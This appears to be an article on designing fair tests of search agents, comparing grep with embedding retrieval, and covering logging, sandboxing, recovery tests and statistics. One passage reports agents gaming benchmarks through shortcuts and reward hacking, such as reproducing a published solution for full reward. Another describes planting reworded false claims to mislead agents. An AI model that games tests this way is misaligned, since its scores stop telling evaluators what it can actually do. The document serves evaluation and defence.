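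Whether an index is worth the cost depends on how often people use it. An index that costs B to build and maintain and saves s per search pays for itself after B / s searches. In one example from Rogut, finding the relevant code took 6,314 tokens with grep and file reads, and 424 with an index. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the index saves about 1.2 cents per search. If it costs $10 to build and maintain, it breaks even after about 850 searches. A large team could reach that number quickly, but one developer on a small project might never reach it.

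### Using both

Because keyword and embedding search find different files, combining their results can beat either one alone. Xue and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

1 / (c + r₁) + 1 / (c + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two ranked lists and c is a constant, often 60. A document that is missing from one list gets nothing for that list. A file in third place on one list and fifth on the other scores 0.031, while a file that comes first on only one list scores 0.016. The method therefore favours files that both searches rank fairly high.

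On 539 new queries set aside for a final test, the combined list had an nDCG@10 of 0.551, compared with 0.533 for embeddings and 0.432 for BM25. The combined list scored 0.578 when the BM25 query included identifiers that a language model had guessed.

Fusion needs two ranked lists, and ordinary grep doesn't rank its results. An agent can instead use a retriever to narrow the collection and then search the selected documents with the shell. Lu and colleagues did this in DR-DCI, which outperformed shell search alone on BrowseComp-Plus.

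The agent can also have both tools and choose between them, as in Cursor. This choice is hard to make in advance. Xue and colleagues tried classifiers and language models, but none could reliably predict from a query whether BM25 or embeddings would do better. An agent can instead try one tool, look at the results and switch.

However, an agent won't necessarily use a new tool well. Rogut suspects that Claude Code gained less from semantic search because it tends to rely on grep. In a 2026 forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a Cursor user with about 250 files saw only grep and file reads in the logs. According to the reply, this is normal, especially with newer models such as Composer 2.5, which Cursor has tuned for that kind of search. The reply adds that searching this way is often faster and more accurate for a project of that size. An earlier version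 of Composer had gained about 24% from semantic search, so the value of an index can change between versions of a model.

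## How to design a test of search behaviour

A search tool's value can depend on the model, the harness and how results reach the model, so a test has to hold these fixed. In a simple design, the same agent answers the same 250 questions over the same files, using a shell in one set of runs and an embedding retriever in the other. The agent then answers the questions again with altered files, which shows how it recovers from a bad search. BrowseComp-Plus is a convenient source of questions because people have already marked the evidence for each one.

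### Settings to hold fixed

| Setting | Value for both agents |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, with the same temperature and reasoning effort |
| Harness | One loop, with the same rule for clearing old outputs |
| Prompt | One text, apart from the description of the search tool |
| File reader | Up to 200 lines per call |
| Output cap | 20,000 characters per call, delivered inline |
| Time limit | 60 seconds per command |
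| Budget | 2 million tokens, then one request for a final answer without tools |

Using the same values for both agents matters more than which values are chosen. A limit on tokens is fairer than a limit on tool calls, because one shell command can contain several searches. Both agents need the file reader, because an agent that sees only the start of each retrieved document has a disadvantage unrelated to ranking.

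Prompts can easily favour one tool. Li and colleagues tell their shell agent to run several searches at once and to rule out competing answers. If only one agent got this advice, the test would measure the advice as well as the tool. In Sen and colleagues' Chronos harness, the prompt contains hints that change with the type of question, and these may help one search method more than the other.

The final request matters because some agents search until they run out of budget. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a decisive passage into the context of an agent running the model Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, the agent still used up its search budget and returned no answer. A test should count such runs as failures rather than exclude them.

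A pilot with about 20 extra questions is enough to find bugs. After the pilot, the settings, scoring method and planned comparisons should stay fixed, and the results should exclude the pilot questions.

### What to log

Suppose the agent runs `rg -n "treatment" abstracts | head -n 50`. The harness should save a record like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | Question 41, original files, shell, first run |
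| Turn and duration | Turn 7, 0.4 seconds |
| Pattern | `treatment`, as a regular expression |
| Scope | The folder `abstracts`, 5,183 files |
| Exit codes | 0 for `rg`, 0 for `head` |
| Error messages | None |
| Bytes returned | 31,900 |
| Bytes shown to the model | 20,000 |

The test should also save the full command and output. With GNU grep, an exit code of 141 usually means only that `head` closed the pipe after reading enough lines.

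Comparing the bytes returned with the bytes shown to the model measures how much the harness cut, but not how much `head` dropped. Since the files don't change, a script can repeat each search after the test without `head` and check the full list for evidence documents. This separates three problems that look the same in the final score: the pattern missed the evidence, the evidence was cut from the output, or the model saw it and didn't use it.

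The retriever's log should include the query, the documents returned, their ranks and the text shown. For both agents, the log should also include the grader's output and a hash of the files (a short code that changes if any file does), so someone else can check the score.

### Keeping the agent away from the answers

Li and colleagues switched off web search, web fetching and subagents, and blocked access to the folder with the benchmark data. A stricter version runs each question in a fresh container, an isolated environment with a read-only copy of the files and no network access. The harness runs outside the container, where it calls the model and keeps the answers and the grader. Before the test, the tester should search the container for the text of several questions with `rg -uuu -F`, which also covers hidden and ignored files. A match may mean the container holds a copy of the benchmark.

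Such shortcuts can greatly inflate scores. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. They found shortcuts and reward hacking (getting credit in a way the designers did not intend) in 67.0% of trajectories from one benchmark and 66.7% of tasks in another. In one task, an agent reproduced a published solution and got the full reward of 1.0. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00.

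Under one definition, a score is misleading only if the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens an answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score, though the file still needs to be removed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 checklist, makes a related distinction between task validity and outcome validity. In a test of search behaviour, task validity fails if an agent can succeed without searching, and outcome validity fails if the grader marks a wrong answer as correct.

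### Controls for memory

The simplest control is to ask the same model every question with no tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp and gave each model four attempts per question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

Subtracting the score without tools from the score with search does not show how much search contributed. In another test, the researchers removed all the labelled evidence from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but let the agents search what was left. MiniMax M2.5 then scored 8.0%, and the average of six models was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. Search had apparently led the agents away from answers they could have remembered.

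The paper treats this drop as a failure, but some of it could be good behaviour. An agent that is supposed to answer from the files should not give a remembered answer when the files don't support it. The prompt must state whether the agent may answer from memory.

Two other controls change the material:

- **Altered facts.** A script could rename Don Quixote's horse from Rocinante to Almirante in every passage. An agent that answers "Rocinante" is using its memory. The change has to cover every spelling and every file name, or the files will contradict one another.
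- **New documents.** LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. Every model scored below 2% without tools. Search agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. Questions like these lose their value once newer models have trained on the facts.

A script can also check the log to see whether the rare words in each search pattern came from the question, an earlier output or neither. LiveBrowseComp found that more than half of the queries it analysed used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. This does not always mean that the model remembered the answer, since it may only have supplied a useful synonym.

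### Three altered versions of the files

An invented question shows how the recovery tests work: which company supplied the Eastmere waterworks with pumps in 2019?

| Version | What the files contain | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Eastmere waterworks bought pumps from Tarrant in 2019" | Tarrant |
| Changed wording | "In 2019, Tarrant supplied lifting equipment to the treatment plant at Eastmere" | Tarrant |
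| Wrong match | The original sentence and "Eastmere waterworks bought pumps from Pell in 2018" | Tarrant |
| Removed evidence | Nothing that identifies the 2019 supplier | The files do not say |

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets up tool failures in a similar way. It fixes in advance whether an agent can succeed by retrying, must switch tools or should stop, so that the test can distinguish a good decision from a lucky retry.

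Each question needs its own altered copy of the collection, because a document planted for one question could mislead the agent on another. The retriever's index must match the altered files. If a deleted file stays in the index, the two agents are no longer searching the same collection.

#### Changed wording

The editor should replace the question's distinctive words in the evidence. Replacing the words that one agent happened to search for would target the edits at that agent. The editor then runs a script to confirm that the obvious patterns, here `Eastmere waterworks` and `pumps`, no longer match the evidence. Someone who hasn't seen the edits should be able to find the passage, or the test will measure only how obscure the new wording is. Accents and name variants, which caused trouble for Salemi and colleagues' agent, make good test cases.

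#### A plausible wrong match

The sentence about Pell is true, but it answers a question about a different year. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that such evidence can make agents answer a similar question instead of the one they were asked. Prompting agents to check every condition reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure this weakness.

A false claim is a harder test, especially if several documents repeat it. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection, which overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had got right. They also tested copies of the true claim in the same style. Without this control, agents could do well by distrusting anything that looks planted. A simple word-based classifier could barely separate the true claims from the false ones, scoring 0.60 to 0.68, where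 0.5 is guessing.

The source of the wrong matches can also bias the comparison. *RIVO* (2026) collects them by taking the top results of an embedding retriever and removing the documents that contain evidence. These wrong matches will tend to be hardest for an embedding retriever, so a fair test should collect half of them with keyword searches.

#### Removed evidence

Deleting every file that contains the answer's exact text can still leave the answer in the corpus, because gold documents can also paraphrase or imply it. Chandradevan and colleagues deleted every passage from the relevant articles, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer. They kept only questions for which none of the other top 50 search results contained the answer.

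A shell agent can reach far more than 50 results, so this test needs a stricter check. After the deletions, a strong agent that knows the answer should search the remaining files for anything that supports it. Unrelated documents of similar length can replace the deleted ones so that gaps in the file numbers don't reveal the deletions.

A test of whether an agent abstains correctly has to delete the answer itself, not just a clue that leads to it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a politician's party. It first found a passage naming Linda Lingle as a former governor of Hawaii, then used that name to find the party. Without the first passage, that search would have failed, but an agent that abstained would be wrong because the answer would still be in the collection.

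### Scoring recovery

| Test | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | Recovery rate: of the runs whose first search missed the evidence, the share that later displayed it and gave the right answer | Turns to recover |
| Wrong match | Switch rate: of the questions answered correctly with the original files, the share that now get the planted answer | Share of runs that displayed the true evidence |
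| Removed evidence | Abstention gap: the abstention rate here minus the rate with the original files | Share of answers that are correct from memory |

A test should define recovery strictly. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), on agents that control robots, traced each of 12,163 failed actions to the first later action with a verified recovery. Lifting an empty gripper after a missed grasp did not count, even if the agent had meant to lift it. Similarly, a second search that prints some lines should count as a recovery only if those lines include the evidence. Counting only the first failure in each run stops long runs from dominating the result.

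The average number of turns to recover can mislead because it leaves out runs that never recover. Suppose ten runs start with a failed search. Three recover after one turn, two after three turns and one after nine, while four never recover. The average for the six that recovered is 3 turns. An agent that recovered only in the three easiest runs would average 1 turn, which looks better. Reporting the share of all runs that had recovered by a given turn, as *AgentRoboCritic* does, is clearer. In this example, the share is 30% after one turn, 50% after three and 60% after nine.

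The wrong-match test needs the second score, whether the agent retrieved the true passage, to show why an agent switched to the false answer. In Yang and colleagues' test, most of the false answers came from failing to retrieve that passage. With eight false copies in the collection, agents gave the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases when they had retrieved the true passage and in 70% to 85% when they had not.

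The abstention gap is how much more often an agent abstains with the evidence deleted than with it present. It is necessary because an agent that always abstains would get full marks on the removed-evidence test. In the *EchoSpec* tests, one model abstained on 47% of questions with the evidence deleted, but like every model tested, it abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points less often with the evidence present.

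All three tests also need a second run with the original files. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran agents on tasks in which a tool failed once, and on the same tasks without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate near 60% could mean that the fault did no harm. For the switch rate, the first run with the original files identifies the questions the agent answers correctly, and the second shows how many of those it gets wrong even when the files are unchanged.

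The two agents will answer different questions correctly, so their switch rates are comparable only on the questions that both got right in the first run. Accuracy on all 250 questions should appear beside the switch rates.

Kraishan also measures extra effort by subtracting the average number of steps in fault-free runs from the number of steps after a fault. The study counts an agent as repeating itself if it calls the same tool three or more times in a row. That rule would not work for a shell agent, which uses the same tool for everything, so the test should compare the search patterns and folders instead.

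The full test needs 2,500 runs, with five per question (two with the original files and three with altered ones). At the average costs Li and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 nano, these runs would cost about $190, not including the index, the no-search runs or paying people to check the edits.

### Sampling error

If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

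√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way.

When both agents answer the same questions, the comparison should use the questions on which they differ. In Li and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the shell agent was right on 176 questions and only the retrieval agent was right on 76. McNemar's test compares these two counts, b and c:

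(b − c)² / (b + c) = (176 − 76)² / (176 + 76) = 10,000 / 252 ≈ 39.7.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time. If b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer.

The size of the lead is (b − c) / n, or 100 / 830 = 12.0 points. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 1.9 points here, so the 95% interval runs from 8.4 to 15.7 points. The 11.0-point lead in the paper's percentages would also be significant, but the mismatch suggests that the two sets of figures come from different runs or different scoring. Anyone who publishes a paired test should check that they agree.

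These formulas also give the number of questions a test needs. If one agent is right and the other wrong on 30% of questions, as happened here, detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 235 questions. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 940, which is more than BrowseComp-Plus has.

Small task sets leave more room for chance than researchers sometimes suggest. *Bench2Robust* gives a noise floor of about 5 to 7 points for its smallest sets, which have 50 to 114 tasks. That is about one standard error for a score near 50%, so a difference larger than the noise floor could still be due to chance.

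For a proportion from a small group, such as a recovery rate, the Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors. If 12 of 20 runs recover, the Wilson interval is 39% to 78%. Testing three recovery scores also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 3, the next with 0.05 / 2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

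### Repeated runs

Running every question three times does not turn 100 questions into 300. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same question and B the variance between questions. With k runs per question, the standard error is

√((B + W / k) / n).

Suppose an agent scores 80% and two runs disagree on 20% of the questions. The within-question variance W is half of that disagreement rate, 0.10, and the between-question variance B is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.06. With 100 questions, running each question three times instead of once reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 3.1 points. Running 300 different questions once each costs about the same and reduces it to 2.3 points. Adding questions is therefore usually better than repeating runs, but repeated runs are still useful when good questions are scarce or when the agent's consistency matters in itself.

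A bootstrap handles repeated runs without this formula. A program draws 250 questions at random from the 250, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs of each question it draws. It then calculates the difference between the agents. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences give the interval. Drawing individual runs instead of questions would make the interval too narrow.

### Errors by model judges

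Language models usually grade the answers, because string matching rejects correct answers written in a different form. Li and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the question, the response and the correct answer, and tell it to compare the answers without solving the problem. For the recovery tests, the judge also needs separate labels for the planted answer, other wrong answers, abstentions and missing answers. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests without evidence, Qwen3.5 abstained in 2.0% of its responses. Another 14.4% had no single usable answer, mostly because of technical failures, so counting these as abstentions would have made the model look far more cautious than it was.

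A judge that makes errors at the same rates for both agents shrinks the measured difference between their scores. Suppose the true scores are 80% and 69%, and the judge rejects 4% of correct answers and accepts 4% of wrong ones. The measured scores would be 77.6% and 67.5%, a gap of 10.1 points instead of 11. Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. The judge should therefore see only the final answer, with no sign of which tool produced it.

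Pagadala and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the main judge. A second model graded gpt-oss's own answers, so that no model was the only judge of its own answers, and a random 20% of the other responses, to measure agreement. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so people should check every question on which the two search agents differ and a random sample of the rest.

An automatic judge can mark acceptable answers as wrong. In Liang and colleagues' study, a judge marked 1,674 search runs as wrong, and annotators later discarded 431 of them. One of the five reasons for discarding a run was that its answer was acceptable and differed only in a name, unit or rounding. A second model graded proposed repairs, and a person who checked its grades overturned 4.2% of its passes but 27.0% of its fails. The overall agreement rate of 91.6% doesn't show that the fails were much less reliable than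 the passes.

Raw agreement also includes matches by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kraishan first asked a judge to sort agents' reactions to a tool result into three categories, but kappa with a human coder was only 0.47. With two categories (whether or not the agent treated the result as a problem), agreement was 85.9% and kappa was 0.69. Kraishan therefore kept only the two categories, which is better than reporting a more detailed breakdown based on unreliable labels.

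### Labelling the cause of a failure

An evaluator can use the log to sort most failures by the last stage the evidence reached. The evidence may never have matched a search, may have matched but been cut off by the output limit, may have appeared in the search results without the agent opening the file, or may have been in the text the agent read. Identifying the decision that caused the failure takes more judgement.

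*AgentRx* (2026) labels the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Its annotators first described failures in their own words, then turned these notes into categories and kept the definitions fixed for the remaining runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests checking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if the candidate step had been right and everything before it had stayed the same. If it could, the step may be only a symptom.

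Annotators can disagree about which step caused a failure, as in Salemi and colleagues' Citibank question. The agent's limit of eight matches hid the bank's own article, and its next search, for the remembered date "1863", led to the wrong bank. In their guidelines, Liang and colleagues say not to blame an exploratory search merely because it was unhelpful. That suggests blaming the search for "1863", since the agent could still have raised the limit after the first search. But a higher limit in the first search would also have prevented the mistake, so another annotator could reasonably choose that step. Liang and colleagues allow for such cases by recording a short range of acceptable steps along with the main one.

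People can agree fairly well on these labels. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators chose the same step in 85.8% of cases and the same broad category in 94.6%, before discussing their differences. Models do less well. In *ReCast* (2026), all three model judges agreed on the step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, and 384 runs needed manual review. Liang and colleagues' best automatic system found the exact step in 44.9% of cases. A judge in this test could be given the correct answer, which that system did not have, but a person should still check at least a sample of the labels.

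Rerunning a failed question with one change can test a diagnosis of why the agent failed. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer first in the search results, but their agents often did not open it. When they put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 than with an irrelevant passage, and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. In a larger comparison, returning 20 results instead of 5 raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points but changed accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

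A hint can test whether the agent failed to understand the problem. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave failed runs either ten more rounds or a description of the tool fault. Because the hints succeeded, it concludes that agents struggle more to diagnose a fault than to work around it. In the changed-wording test, the equivalent hint tells the agent that the files use different terms from the question. If the agent finds the passage with this hint but not with extra turns alone, it probably misread the empty result.
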